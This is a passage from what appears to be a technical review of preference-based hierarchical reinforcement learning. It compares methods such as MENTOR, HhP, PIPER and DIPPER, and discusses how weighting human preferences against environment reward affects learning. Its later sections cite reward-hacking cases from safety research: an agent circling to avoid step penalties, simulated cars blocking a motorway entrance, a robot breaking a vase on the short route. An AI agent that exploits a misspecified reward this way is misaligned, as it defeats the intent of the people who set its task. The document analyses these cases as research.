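MENTOR learned faster and more consistently than the other methods on six simulated tasks. In four of them, a Fetch robot arm pushes a block, pushes a block past an obstacle, lifts a block, or moves a drawer. In the fifth, a Sawyer arm pushes a puck among obstacles, and the sixth is Four Rooms.

PEBBLE, one of the comparison methods, learns from preferences without a hierarchy. It rarely learned anything useful on these tasks, except for the much easier one of moving the arm to a given point. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that pairwise comparisons alone are poorly suited to tasks where an agent must reach an exact goal. This supports their decision to train movements on a different signal, but MENTOR also has subgoals, a distance limit and a separate explorer, so the result doesn't show how much that decision helped.

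Zhou and colleagues tested MENTOR with one part removed at a time. On FetchPush and FetchPickAndPlace, the agent learned more slowly, performed worse and was less stable when either human feedback or the distance limit was removed. Replacing the two low-level policies with one lowered the success rate even after learning had levelled off. Human feedback plays no part at the lower level, so some of MENTOR's advantage over other methods comes from better exploration rather than from how it uses preferences.

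### Whether a faulty reward model harms the finished agent

A faulty reward model might do no lasting harm if the low-level policy could work alone after training. MENTOR's low-level policy can take any state as its subgoal and is trained on increasingly distant ones, so it might eventually reach the final goal directly. The controller and the reward model would then be needed only during training. But Zhou and colleagues report no test of this, and the controller still chooses the subgoals when MENTOR checks the base policy during training.

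The runs without labels give the idea some support, since the agent still reached 100% success on that task, though it took about twice as long. But these runs only test missing labels, and wrong labels could be worse. The low-level policy learns from the places it visits, so if the labels keep sending the agent to the wrong room, it may gather little experience near the goal before training ends. The ablations also count against the idea, since removing human feedback on the two Fetch tasks reduced performance as well as speed.

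The argument does not apply to agents that keep their controller. HhP trains a separate low-level policy for each subgoal, so the policy that fetches the key cannot also open the door and walk to the goal. The controller still has to order these steps after training, and if it learned the wrong order from a faulty reward model, the agent will follow that order. The same problem arises in any task too long for one low-level policy to complete alone, and designers are most likely to want a hierarchy for those tasks.

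### The disagreement over HhP

Zhou and colleagues also trained their own version of HhP. They found it hard to make the method converge, so they added the relabelling of failed attempts that MENTOR uses. HhP still did worse on FetchPush than HER (hindsight experience replay), a simple single-level method that relies on this relabelling and uses no human feedback. It showed no clear benefit on Four Rooms or the puck task either. It did learn to move the arm to a given point almost perfectly within 4,000 training steps.

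Bougie and Ichise also compared HhP with HER on Fetch tasks, and reported that HhP learned comparable or superior policies with little human feedback. Several differences could explain the conflicting results.

One difference is in the agents' observations. Bougie and Ichise trained on small greyscale images, while FetchPush in the later study provides 25 numbers describing the gripper and the block. HER has to check whether the agent has reached a goal and to substitute new goals, both of which are probably easier with exact coordinates, so HER may have been a stronger baseline in the later study. The papers also describe different robots. Bougie and Ichise report a Sawyer arm whose gripper could move only within a rectangle, and Zhou and colleagues report a Fetch arm.

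The labels also differed. HhP originally learned from people, but Zhou and colleagues used a script for their robot tasks that preferred subgoals close to the target. HhP has no distance limit to correct for this preference. Its original design gives some protection by offering only subgoals that the agent has already visited several times, but Zhou and colleagues do not say whether their version found subgoals this way.

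They also do not say whether they kept the environment return in the controller's reward, with β at 0.7. If they left it out, they removed the part of HhP meant to correct bad advice. The added relabelling works most naturally with a single low-level policy that can pursue any subgoal. The original HhP has one policy per subgoal, so the later version may also have had a different lower level.

Zhou and colleagues blame both levels of HhP for its poor results. They think it makes poor use of human guidance and curiosity, and that it biases the low-level policies. Their results make the complaint about curiosity plausible, since MENTOR also performed worse when a single policy had to both explore and reach subgoals. But their comparison does not separate the effects of the two levels, so HhP's poor results on FetchPush do not show whether a controller should learn from preferences alone or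 from preferences and environment reward together. Comparing these options would require giving MENTOR's controller the environment return as well and leaving everything else unchanged.

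## The view that environment outcomes can replace human judges

A script produced nearly all of MENTOR's labels, but Zhou and colleagues meant it to stand in for people. PIPER leaves people out of the labelling. Its designers think preference labels are a good way to train a controller but that collecting enough of them from people is impractical, so they take the labels from the environment, where the task's reward already shows whether an attempt succeeded. PIPER and its successor, DIPPER, train simulated robot arms this way.

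### Ranking attempts by their outcomes

PIPER compares two attempts at the task, each recorded as the subgoals the controller chose and the states in which it chose them. Each subgoal lasts for k steps. A choice scores 0 if the agent is within a small distance of the final goal when those steps end, and −1 otherwise. The attempt with the higher total wins the comparison.

Suppose each attempt at the key-and-door task has four decisions. An agent that gets through the door and reaches the goal on its last decision scores −3, and one that never reaches the goal scores −4. The first attempt is labeled as preferred because its score is higher. The reward model learns from this label through the Bradley–Terry formula, applied to the sum of the model's predicted rewards over each attempt.

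Early in training, however, nearly every attempt fails, so nearly every comparison is a tie. PIPER's training formula counts a tie as half a vote for each side, which pushes the two sums toward equality. The reward model would therefore learn to score fetching the key and stopping at the door no higher than walking to the far wall.

PIPER deals with this by picking a state that the agent visited in one of the two attempts and ranking both attempts as if that state had been the goal. If the agent ended one of its decisions beside the door in the first attempt but never did in the second, the first attempt ranks higher for the goal "stand beside the door". Two attempts that both failed to reach the original goal can therefore still produce a useful label. The published notation does not list the final goal among the reward model's inputs, but the model presumably receives it, because labels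 for different goals would otherwise contradict each other.

### A steadier reward for the controller

The trained reward model scores each pair of state and subgoal. Like MENTOR, PIPER replaces the old rewards in the controller's memory with the current scores. Because a score depends only on the state and the subgoal, every record of choosing "get the key" from a given square has the same reward, however poorly the low-level policy performed at the time.

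This does not fully eliminate non-stationarity, although *PIPER* says it does. The memory also records where each subgoal led, and PIPER does not correct those records, so the controller still learns from early attempts in which "get the key" led to the wall. The reward model also changes as it trains on new labels. PIPER therefore takes its scores from a second copy of the model, which is updated gradually to match the first. Training was much less stable without this copy.

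### Keeping subgoals within reach

The labels described so far could favor subgoals that the low-level policy cannot reach. MENTOR handles this problem with a distance limit. PIPER uses the low-level policy's value function, V(s, g), which estimates the total reward the policy will collect if it pursues subgoal g from state s. The low-level policy receives −1 at each step away from its subgoal and 0 once it is there, so a subgoal it can reach in 12 steps has a value of about −12, and one it cannot reach has a much lower value. PIPER adds this value, multiplied by a small weight α, to each decision's score before comparing attempts:

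score = sparse reward + α · V(s, g).

The extra term's weight is 0.00001 in a maze task, 0.000001 in a kitchen task and 0.0001 in the other three tasks. In the pick-and-place task, an attempt lasts 50 steps and has about seven decisions. Even if the low-level policy missed every subgoal for all 50 steps, the term would lower the attempt's total by only about 0.04, while sparse reward changes it by at least 1. The term therefore cannot reverse a comparison that the sparse reward has decided. It can only break ties, but ties are common early in training.

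*PIPER* reports that performance suffers when α is too small. This is hard to explain, because under the published rule all sufficiently small positive weights break ties in the same direction and so produce identical labels. The software may also use the value term elsewhere, which anyone rebuilding PIPER would need to check. *PIPER* also warns that a large α leads to degenerate solutions. This is easier to explain, since the controller can then win comparisons by choosing subgoals that require almost no movement.

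### PIPER's results

PIPER was tested on five simulated sparse-reward tasks, with five training runs on each. A robot arm moves its closed gripper through a random four-room maze, picks up a block and carries it to a target, pushes a block, fits a hollow block over a peg, or opens a microwave door. PIPER used no human preference labels, but on every task except the maze, it and the methods compared with it used one human demonstration to help train the low-level policy.

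*PIPER* reports success rates above 50% on challenging tasks where most other methods made no significant progress, but gives the rates for individual tasks only as curves. PIPER did better than the method of Levy and colleagues and a plain two-level agent trained on environment reward. It also beat a single-level agent that learned from the same kind of automatic labels, so the labels alone do not explain its success. A method with hand-designed movements did better than PIPER in the maze, where its only movement was to travel in a straight line to the subgoal, but it made no progress on the other tasks.

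The goal substitution and the value term both helped most on pick-and-place and pushing. Removing either one made only a small difference in the maze and the kitchen.

PIPER also compares its method with a single-level agent trained on a detailed, hand-written reward. That agent did better in the maze and at pushing, did worse at pick-and-place, and failed completely in the kitchen. Automatic preference labels may therefore be unnecessary if a designer can write a good detailed reward.

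In the only comparison involving human labels, PEBBLE, the single-level preference method, did poorly on every task. It used what *PIPER* calls actual human preferences, although a caption groups this test with those based on detailed rewards. Either way, PEBBLE has no hierarchy, so its failure is weak evidence about human labels. A direct test would train PIPER's own controller on labels from people, but *PIPER* does not report one.

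### Training the controller without a reward model

All five of PIPER's designers also worked on DIPPER. *Direct Preference Optimization for Primitive-Enabled Hierarchical RL* (Singh, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) presents DIPPER as a more principled answer to the same two problems, non-stationarity and unreachable subgoals.

They start by describing the hierarchy as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization problem inside another. The inner problem is to find the best low-level policy for the subgoals that a given controller sets. The outer problem is to find the controller that earns the highest return when paired with that ideal low-level policy:

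maximize J(π_H, π_L*), where π_L* is the best low-level policy for π_H's subgoals.

Solving this exactly would mean training the low-level policy to perfection after every change to the controller. Singh and colleagues instead turn the inner problem into a penalty. If V is the value of a subgoal under the current low-level policy and V* is its value under the best possible one, the controller's reward for a decision becomes

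environment reward + α · (V − V*).

The weight α plays the same role as in PIPER, although Singh and colleagues write it as λ. V cannot exceed V*, so the second term is zero at best. In DIPPER, the low-level policy earns 1 for being at its subgoal and 0 otherwise. If the policy has mastered "get the key", V equals V* and there is no penalty. If it could learn to reach the key but still usually fails, V might be 0.2 and V* 0.9, and the penalty is 0.7α.

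This difference from PIPER matters in the locked-door example. If no policy could get from the start to the final goal within the k steps allowed, V and V* are both 0, so "go to the goal" has no penalty. The exact formula penalizes subgoals that the low-level policy has not yet learned to reach, but not impossible ones. V* also takes too much computation to calculate, so DIPPER estimates it with a value network that gets several training updates for each policy update. In practice, the penalty for impossible subgoals depends on that estimate.

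DIPPER then trains the controller by direct preference optimization, a method from language-model research that learns from preference labels without a separate reward model. It relies on a mathematical result about agents that are rewarded for varying their choices as well as for doing well. In the best such agent, the logarithm of an option's probability, times a constant c, equals how much better that option is than the overall value of the state. The controller's own probabilities can therefore do the work of a reward model's scores. For each attempt, DIPPER computes

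S = sum over decisions of [c · log π_H(g | s) − α · (V − V*)],

and the predicted chance that the first attempt is better is 1 / (1 + exp(S₂ − S₁)). Singh and colleagues write c as β, but it controls how varied the choices are and has nothing to do with the β in HhP.

Suppose two attempts each consist of one decision from the same square, c is 1, and there is no penalty. The controller chooses "get the key" with probability 0.3 and "walk to the far wall" with probability 0.1. The predicted chance that the key attempt is better is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75%. If the key attempt is labelled better, training makes the key more likely and the wall less likely, with the update scaled by 0.25. If α is 1 and V − V* is −0.5 for the key and 0 for the wall, the prediction rises to 83% and the scale factor drops to 0.17. The controller then shifts more slowly towards the key, a subgoal that the low-level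 policy has not yet mastered.

This method also avoids one of PIPER's remaining problems. DIPPER's controller does not estimate future rewards from stored records of where each subgoal led, so outdated records can harm its training only through the labels.

Labels based on environment outcomes can still become outdated as the low-level policy improves. Singh and colleagues call the labels stationary because they depend on the states the agent reached and not on the low-level policy's behaviour, but that behaviour led the agent to those states. If an attempt to get the key failed because the low-level policy was still poor, the label counts against choosing the key even after the policy has improved. Human judgements of subgoals can be steadier, since a person who knows the task would prefer the key whether or not the agent managed to fetch it.

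### How much labelling DIPPER needs

Replacing human judges makes sense for a method that needs as many labels as DIPPER, which used about 10,000 comparisons for each of its four tasks (PIPER's tasks without the hollow block). At the 1.6 seconds per answer that HhP's annotators took, 10,000 labels would take about four and a half hours, and labeling for all five training runs on all four tasks would take roughly 90 hours. Comparing whole attempts would probably be slower than comparing two images, as HhP's annotators did.

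The labeling effort required depends as much on the method as on the people doing the labeling. HhP and MENTOR each used fewer than 200 labels in some of their tests. PIPER and DIPPER therefore do not show that human labels are impractical for hierarchical agents in general.

### DIPPER's results

DIPPER did better than the other methods at pick-and-place, pushing and the kitchen task, again with one human demonstration for each. In the maze, three other hierarchical methods, including that of Levy and colleagues, did better than DIPPER. Singh and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% over the best competing methods but don't say whether they mean percentage points. They give success rates only as curves, and the highest values marked on the charts are 40% for pick-and-place, 30% for pushing and 80% for the kitchen. DIPPER apparently still failed most of its attempts at the first two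 tasks.

On every task, DIPPER beat a version of PIPER without goal substitution. Singh and colleagues removed goal substitution to make the comparison fair, since DIPPER does not use it either. But it was one of the parts that helped PIPER most on pick-and-place and pushing, so the result does not show that DIPPER is better than the complete PIPER.

In the ablations, DIPPER did worse without the reachability term. Giving the term too little weight led to unreachable subgoals, while too much weight made the controller repeat trivial subgoals and fail the task. The constant c also needed tuning, because setting it too high caused too much exploration and setting it too low caused too little.

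Singh and colleagues propose two measures of whether DIPPER solves the underlying problems: the average distance between the subgoal and the place the agent reached, and the low-level policy's estimate of how well it will do. DIPPER scored well on both, which is reasonable evidence that its subgoals are reachable, but a controller that always chose the agent's current position as the subgoal would also score well. The measures are weaker evidence about non-stationarity because neither tracks how the result of a given subgoal changes during training.

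### Language models that plan and act

*EPO* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar approach to agents built from language models. One model chooses subgoals for a simulated household robot, and another chooses its actions. Given an instruction to wash an apple, for example, the first model lists short subgoals, and the second turns each into movements and actions such as picking up an object.

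Their method, Environment Preference Optimization, is for cases where only some training tasks come with correct subgoals and actions. A third language model serves as the reward model. It receives the task, a proposed subgoal or action, and feedback from the environment, which consists of the objects the robot can see and whether its attempts to handle them succeeded. Zhao and colleagues train it to give high scores to correct answers from the annotated tasks and low scores to randomly chosen wrong ones. It then ranks the agent's proposals on the remaining tasks. Both levels of the agent learn from these rankings through direct preference optimization, with an extra term that pulls them towards the top-ranked answer.

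In one case, an instruction led the untrained planner to look for a cup when the room contained only a mug. After preference training, the planner chose the mug.

The tests used ALFRED, a collection of household tasks in 120 simulated indoor scenes. The complete system succeeded on 62.4% of test tasks in unfamiliar scenes, against 50.4% for the best earlier system in the comparison. A separate experiment varied the share of training tasks that had annotations. The table gives success rates in unfamiliar validation scenes.

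| Share of tasks with annotations | Supervised training only | With preference training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 53.8% | 54.8% |
| 90% | 52.9% | 54.5% |
| 10% | 46.9% | 50.9% |

Preference training helped most when annotations were scarce. With 10% of the annotations, it recovered more than half of the 6.9 points that supervised training had lost. With all of them, it added only 1 point. Zhao and colleagues got a much larger gain by giving the planner feedback on which interactions had succeeded, without any preference training, which raised its success rate from 44.0% to 53.8%.

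These labels depend partly on human annotations, from which the reward model learned what counts as a correct subgoal. The setup provides no environment reward. The method extends a limited amount of human knowledge to new tasks, whereas PIPER's labels contain no human judgement beyond the choice of goal.

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes more directly. Its method, Hierarchical Preference Learning, trains a single language model, so the hierarchy is in the training data, not the agent. It divides an expert's attempt into groups of actions, such as walking to the fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. For each group, a fixed earlier version of the agent produces an alternative of the same length. The method then estimates the value of each by having the earlier version finish the task several times and averaging the final rewards.

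If the agent succeeds in four out of five trials after the expert's actions and in one out of five after its own, the estimates are 0.8 and 0.2. The gap of 0.6 makes this an easy comparison, and training starts with short, easy comparisons before adding longer ones and ones with smaller gaps. Repeated trials can show how much better one option is, while PIPER's labels show only which option did better. The estimates don't shift during training because they come from a fixed version of the agent, but this also means they don't reflect what the agent can do after it improves.

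### What outcome labels cannot add

Labels derived from environment reward contain no new information about what people want. PIPER's main label compares two reward totals that the agent could have computed itself, and discards the size of the difference. Any benefit must come from the form of the training signal: a score for every decision, useful comparisons between failures, and a reward that changes less as the low-level policy improves.

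PIPER and DIPPER are designed to make learning stable on tasks whose reward is already correct. When success means a block is at a target, for example, a designer can write that condition exactly, so human judges have nothing to correct. Singh and colleagues add that working without annotators removes the risks of annotator bias and misuse of personal data.

The PIPER and DIPPER experiments are stronger evidence for the complete systems than for the preference labels. PIPER differs from the plain two-level agent in its goal substitution and value term as well as its labels. The comparison closest to a clean test is between DIPPER without its reachability term and the plain two-level agent, because they differ mainly in how the controller learns. Singh and colleagues tested both, but they discuss each only in comparison with the full DIPPER.

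Human advice can still be useful when the reward is correct. People may know how to reach a goal that the agent has never reached. In HhP, human labels beat synthetic ones on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where outcome labels can't credit fetching the key until the agent has done it by chance.

If the reward is wrong or incomplete, the labels have the same fault. Two attempts that reach the target equally quickly get the same sparse reward, even if the arm hits a wall in one of them. *PIPER* acknowledges that people may prefer the safer attempt and that its labels may miss this. It suggests adding a reward for safe movement and a second value function that steers the controller towards safe subgoals. But someone would then have to define safe movement precisely enough to reward it, while a person comparing the two attempts could choose the one without the collision.

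## The view that human preference supplies what the environment reward leaves out

Cases like the arm that hits a wall lead some researchers to conclude that environment reward is incomplete, and that human preference has to remain part of what the agent optimizes even after it has learned the task. If people want the arm to go around the wall and the detour takes longer, doing what they want lowers the return, but the lower return does not show that the agent trusted them too much.

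### A vase on the short route

The usual example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water is in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can penalize breaking it, but a real room contains many other things the designer could forget.

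The key-and-door task shows the same problem if a vase stands on the short route to the key. An agent that walks through the vase reaches the goal on step 100, and one that goes around it arrives on step 110. With γ = 0.99, the returns are about 0.37 and 0.33. The environment gives no reward for leaving the vase intact, so further training only makes the agent break it more reliably.

Wang (2024), in *Towards Socially and Morally Aware RL agent*, ran almost exactly this test in a 10-by-10 grid world with a key, an exit door and one vase on the shortest route. An agent trained on environment reward alone hit the vase 215 times in 300 test episodes. A second agent also learned from the language model GPT-3.5, which rated breaking a vase at −3 on a scale from −10 to 10, while reaching the goal earned 100. This agent never hit the vase, but it also had a safeguard that sometimes stopped it from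 stepping onto a badly rated square, so the extra reward may not fully explain the result.

To get through another of Wang's grids, the agent had to either kill one person or break ten vases. The language model's ratings totaled −10 for killing the person and −30 for breaking the vases, which favored killing the person. When Wang had the model compare the two whole routes, it ranked breaking the vases higher, and the agent eventually learned to do that. Comparing whole routes can therefore capture a priority that a sum of separate ratings gets wrong.

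### A robot that learns from choices and reasons

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, by Nayak, Shaik and colleagues, applies this view to a simulated off-road robot that must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. A single policy sets the robot's speed and turning rate, with no separate controller or subgoals, so the results are relevant to combining the two rewards but not to hierarchy.

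Annotators compared 350 pairs of recorded drives, each pair with the same start, goal and obstacles. They picked the better drive and marked their reasons, such as safe clearance, a shorter path or smoothness. The reward model learned to predict the choices and the reasons. A regularization term discouraged large scores and abrupt changes from one step to the next. Nayak and colleagues then froze the reward model and trained the robot on the environment reward plus λ times the model's score.

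With λ = 0.2, the share of drives that reached the goal without a collision rose from 67.5% to 77.5%, while the average path length barely changed. This is encouraging, but supporters of a bonus would also predict a higher success rate, because the environment reward already covers reaching the goal and avoiding collisions. It also penalizes jerky control and getting close to obstacles, so the human labels mostly adjusted the importance of things the designers had already thought of.

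Obstacle clearance and human ratings are better evidence for this view. For the ratings, three annotators compared pairs of drives without knowing which policy had produced them. The table shows how the results depended on how Nayak and colleagues trained the reward model.

| Reward model trained on | Success, λ = 0.1 | Success, λ = 0.2 | Obstacle clearance, λ = 0.2 | Chosen by annotators, λ = 0.2 |
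|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 66.7% | 65.0% | 1.78 | 23.1% |
| Choices and reasons | 73.3% | 68.3% | 2.01 | 66.6% |
| Choices, with regularization | 75.0% | 81.7% | 2.05 | 81.8% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularization | 78.3% | 73.3% | 2.18 | 80.0% |

With a reward learned from the annotators' choices alone, the robot succeeded about as often as it did with environment reward alone, and the annotators usually rejected its drives. Nayak and colleagues do not state clearly which policy's drives these were compared with. If it was the policy trained on environment reward alone, people liked the robot's drives less when it was trained on the human reward.

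Regularization helped more than reasons did. At λ = 0.2, regularization without reason labels gave the highest success rate, and adding reasons slightly increased clearance but reduced success. This could be a real tradeoff between safety and finishing the task, or it could be noise. The study used 30 test drives per method across four scenes, and it reports the full method's success rate at λ = 0.2 as 77.5% in the main comparison but 73.3% in the table, without explaining the difference. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also reports limited benefits from simply adding a reason-prediction term, which recovered only a modest part of the accuracy the reward model had lost on block-moving tasks that differed from the training tasks.

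### Written instructions for each level

People may care about the order in which a hierarchical agent does its subtasks or about how it carries them out. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, by Qian, Diaz and colleagues, provides a separate reward for each. People describe what they want in writing instead of comparing pairs of options.

The high-level reward can depend on the previous subtask as well as on the current state and the next subtask. The system adds each written reward to the usual one for its level:

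controller's reward = environment reward + reward for the choice of subtask

low-level reward = reward for completing the subtask + reward for how the agent does it.

Qian and colleagues prove that a single reward based only on state and action cannot express some instructions. Suppose an agent puts either an apple or an egg in the sink and ends up in the same state either way. Its owner wants it to fetch the other food next. The right choice depends on which food the agent put in the sink, but the state does not record this, so the reward for each choice is the same in both cases.

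GPT-4o, a language model, writes the rewards as short programs. It receives the instructions, a task description and the approximate size of the task's own reward, so that it can keep its rewards in proportion to it. The system discards programs with errors and trains low-level policies on the rest. It keeps the policies that complete their subtasks often enough, trains controllers to use them, and drops any agent whose environment return falls below a threshold. The instructions therefore shape how an agent behaves, as long as it still earns this minimum return.

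Qian and colleagues tested this on three simulated tasks. In a rescue task, the robot had to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on the other, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In a household task, it had to alternate between apples and eggs, and keep away from a stool when handling eggs. In a cooking task, where the low-level policies were fixed, it had to chop vegetables in a given order. The table shows the share of agents that followed their instructions fully. For the two methods that use a language model, it includes only agents that completed the task.

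| Task | Environment reward only | One written reward for both levels | Separate written rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Cooking | 0% | 10.0% | 92.9% |

The cooking result has a different cause from the other two. A single reward can express the chopping order, and when experts wrote the rewards by hand, the agent followed that order every time under both designs. But the single reward was much harder for the language model to write, because writing it required working out from coordinates which vegetable the agent was chopping.

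Thirty people then rated videos of the rescue and cooking agents from 1 to 5. On the rescue task, agents with separate rewards scored 4.64 overall, compared with 3.46 for those with a single reward. On the cooking task, the scores were 4.47 and 1.70. The raters judged how well the behaviour matched a written instruction, so their scores do not show whether they would have wanted that behaviour themselves.

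Following instructions also reduced the environment return on some tasks in these experiments. Qian and colleagues report each agent's total score and the part it earned for following instructions, and the difference between the two is the environment return. With expert-written rewards for each level, this return fell from about 31.6 to 27.6 on the household task, a loss of 13%, and from 0.75 to 0.70 on the cooking task. On the rescue task, it fell by only about 1%, well within the variation between runs. Someone who looked only at environment return would conclude that the instructions had made the household agent worse, although it was the one doing what its user had asked.

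### Skills that already reflect preferences

People can also shape an agent's low-level skills before it has a task. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) builds on methods that teach an agent many different ways of moving without environment reward. These methods can produce skills that nobody wants. The paper's example is a humanoid robot that carries a glass of water on its back to deliver it.

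Their agent has one policy, which takes a short list of numbers as an extra input, and each setting of those numbers is a skill. The diversity reward encourages different settings to take the agent far away in different directions. A reward model trained on comparisons of behaviour supplies the human part:

reward = α × human reward + diversity reward.

This α is the weight on human preference, unlike the α in MENTOR and PIPER. With α at 0, the skills covered a whole simulated circular room, including its four hazardous areas. Larger values produced skills that avoided the hazards but covered less of the room. A designer may not know in advance which balance is best, so Hussonnois and colleagues also trained a version that takes α as an input. The user can then choose α after training without giving more feedback. This worked for values between those used in training but not outside that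 range.

They then trained a controller to reach random goals in the room by choosing among the finished skills. The controller received sparse environment reward for reaching the goal and no information about the hazards.

| Source of the skills | Goals reached | Average hazard cost |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity reward only | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Diversity and human reward together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Human reward first, then diversity | 68.9% | 3.9 |

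Combining the rewards cut the hazard cost by 44% and the success rate by one percentage point. The controller never received a preference label or a penalty for entering a hazard, so the improvement came entirely from the skills available to it. Putting human reward first was safer still, but left the controller with too few skills to reach many of the goals.

The controller chose a new skill at every step, so the result does not show that the benefit would carry over to long subtasks. The preference labels in this test came from a script. In a separate check, the researchers made 1,400 comparisons themselves in an hour and trained a reward model on them. That model supplied the labels during skill training, and the results were similar but noisier.

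In a later paper, *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026), people label the agent's behaviour by type, such as running or jumping, or mark it as irrelevant. The weight on the human signal starts at zero and grows with the number of labels collected, so the agent explores freely at first and follows people more closely as it learns more about what they want.

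### Which signal defines success

The formulas in this section look much like the one in HhP, but a designer would interpret a conflict between human preferences and the environment reward differently. Bougie and Ichise use the environment reward to judge human advice. On the view that the environment reward is incomplete, human preferences show where that reward is wrong. A designer who sees preferences as advice could remove the bonus once the agent reliably reaches the goal. But if only the bonus keeps the agent from breaking the vase, the agent would learn to break it again after the bonus is removed.

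*Residual Reward Models* (2025) formalizes this view by assuming that the true reward is the sum of a reward known in advance and a remainder that must be learned from preferences. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026) divide the reward in a similar way in *CoRe*, though their labels come from a model that interprets video. Their example is a robot that drives in a nail with the handle of the hammer, which completes the task in a way nobody intended.

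Sometimes the environment reward is clearly at fault. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) uses a grid world that paid +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for each step forward and nothing for turning. Walking three squares to the goal would earn −2, so the agent turned in circles. A simulated user marked this behaviour as unwanted, and about three marked examples were enough to correct it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) includes a task in which automated cars earn reward for a high average speed and learn to block a motorway entrance so that nobody can merge. The paper's method uses preferences to learn a correction to the reward, concentrating on behaviour that the original reward overrates.

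The vase is a harder case because two explanations fit all the data. Suppose 20 people compare the two routes and all prefer the long one. The agent has tried both routes many times, and its returns are 0.37 for the short route and 0.33 for the long one. Perhaps people care about the vase and the environment reward omits it. Or perhaps the vase is a worthless prop that the annotators mistook for an heirloom, and the owner would rather have the key sooner. A thousand more labels from people with the same belief, or a thousand more episodes, would not favor either explanation.

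In the locked-door case, unlike the vase case, the environment rewards the result the person wants. A person who wrongly favors "go to the goal" is mistaken only about the means, and the agent's failures reveal the mistake. The agent's success on the short route is not evidence of the vase's value, because the environment reward never measured it. But in both cases a training algorithm receives the same label, one favoring the option with the lower return.

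Labels and returns alone can't show whether an annotator is mistaken or wants something the reward leaves out, but the annotator's reasons can help. Counting the steps can correct someone who prefers the long route because it looks shorter, but not someone who prefers it because it keeps a vase from being broken. Other evidence about people's wishes can also be insufficient. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes a method that infers what people want from the state in which they have left a room. When the vase stood far from any route the person would have taken, finding it intact gave no information about the person's wishes, and the agent broke it.

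Experiments do not resolve the question either, because researchers must first choose a measure of success, and that choice determines whether the environment reward or the human feedback is correct by definition. Bougie and Ichise score their Atari agents by game points, which makes the environment reward the standard. Gajcin et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. score theirs by a "true" reward hidden from the agent, and they design their simulated human feedback to agree with it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) makes the choice explicit. In one of its tasks, the agent earns reward for reaching a goal, but a separate performance score deducts 5 or 10 points if the agent pushes a box to where it cannot be moved back, because the designers decided that the box mattered.

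Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that when two learned rewards conflict, at least one of the methods used to learn them has produced a wrong reward with high confidence. The agent should therefore remain uncertain until it can find out more, rather than decide in advance which source to trust. For example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually bought cheap ones. Her assistant should treat every reasonable balance of price and time as possible, and ask her before booking. They also want an agent to pause before any action that would permanently rule out something its user might want. In the grid world, the agent should go around the vase and ask, because it can take the short route next time but cannot repair the vase. However, an agent that takes too many possibilities seriously may hardly act at all.

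## How the weight decides which signal wins

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose that an agent consult its user when two sources of reward conflict. Most designers instead settle the conflict before training by choosing a weight, such as the β of 0.7 that HhP puts on environment return. Whether experience can then correct a bad preference depends on the weight, the units of the two signals and how often the controller can collect the bonus.

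### When experience overrules a mistaken preference

Suppose the controller can choose subgoal A or subgoal B, and its reward for each is β times the environment return plus 1 − β times the preference bonus. A is the better choice, but people prefer B. The controller learns to choose A only if

β × (return of A − return of B) > (1 − β) × (bonus of B − bonus of A).

In an invented example, A leads to the goal 60% of the time and B 20%. A success is worth 1, so A's return is higher by 0.4, while the bonus favors B by 0.8. At β = 0.7 the left side is 0.28 and the right side 0.24, so the controller settles on A. At β = 0.6 the left side is 0.24 and the right side 0.32, so it settles on B, which succeeds a third as often. The two sides are equal at β = 2/3.

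With β at 0.7 and a bonus gap of 0.8, A therefore has to succeed about 34 percentage points more often than B for the controller to choose it. Early in training, an unskilled low-level policy might reach the goal after 10% of A choices and 5% of B choices. The controller would then follow the bad advice and choose B, even though A has succeeded more often. Discounting can also lead it to choose B. If success comes on the 100th step and γ is 0.99, the difference in return shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.15, which is too small for A to win at β = 0.7.

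Before the first success both returns are 0, so the bonus determines the controller's choice at any β below 1. Supporters of a bonus want this when the advice is good. When the advice is bad, the controller has to try A occasionally despite the bonus. If it tries A in one episode out of 20, its first success with A comes after about 33 episodes on average. No value of β can produce that success if the controller never tries A.

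### Putting the two signals on one scale

Nayak and colleagues leave the environment reward at full size and multiply the human reward by λ. This is the same weighting in another notation. Dividing the β formula by β gives

return + ((1 − β) / β) × bonus,

so λ = (1 − β) / β. A β of 0.7 corresponds to a λ of about 0.43, and the λ of 0.2 that Nayak and colleagues tested corresponds to a β of about 0.83. The division multiplies every reward by the same positive number, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) note in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this does not change which policy is best.

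Neither number means much unless the scales of both signals are known. If the reward for reaching the goal is +10 instead of +1, the environment's side of the condition grows tenfold, and a β of 0.7 works like a β of 0.96. The bonus side can also shift, because HhP divides its scores by σ, which changes during training. If σ rises from 1 to 2, the bonus gap in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and A wins even at β = 0.6, by 0.24 to 0.16. Using HhP's β of 0.7 in a system with a different σ, or no σ, therefore doesn't preserve HhP's balance between the signals.

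### When repeating a choice pays better than finishing

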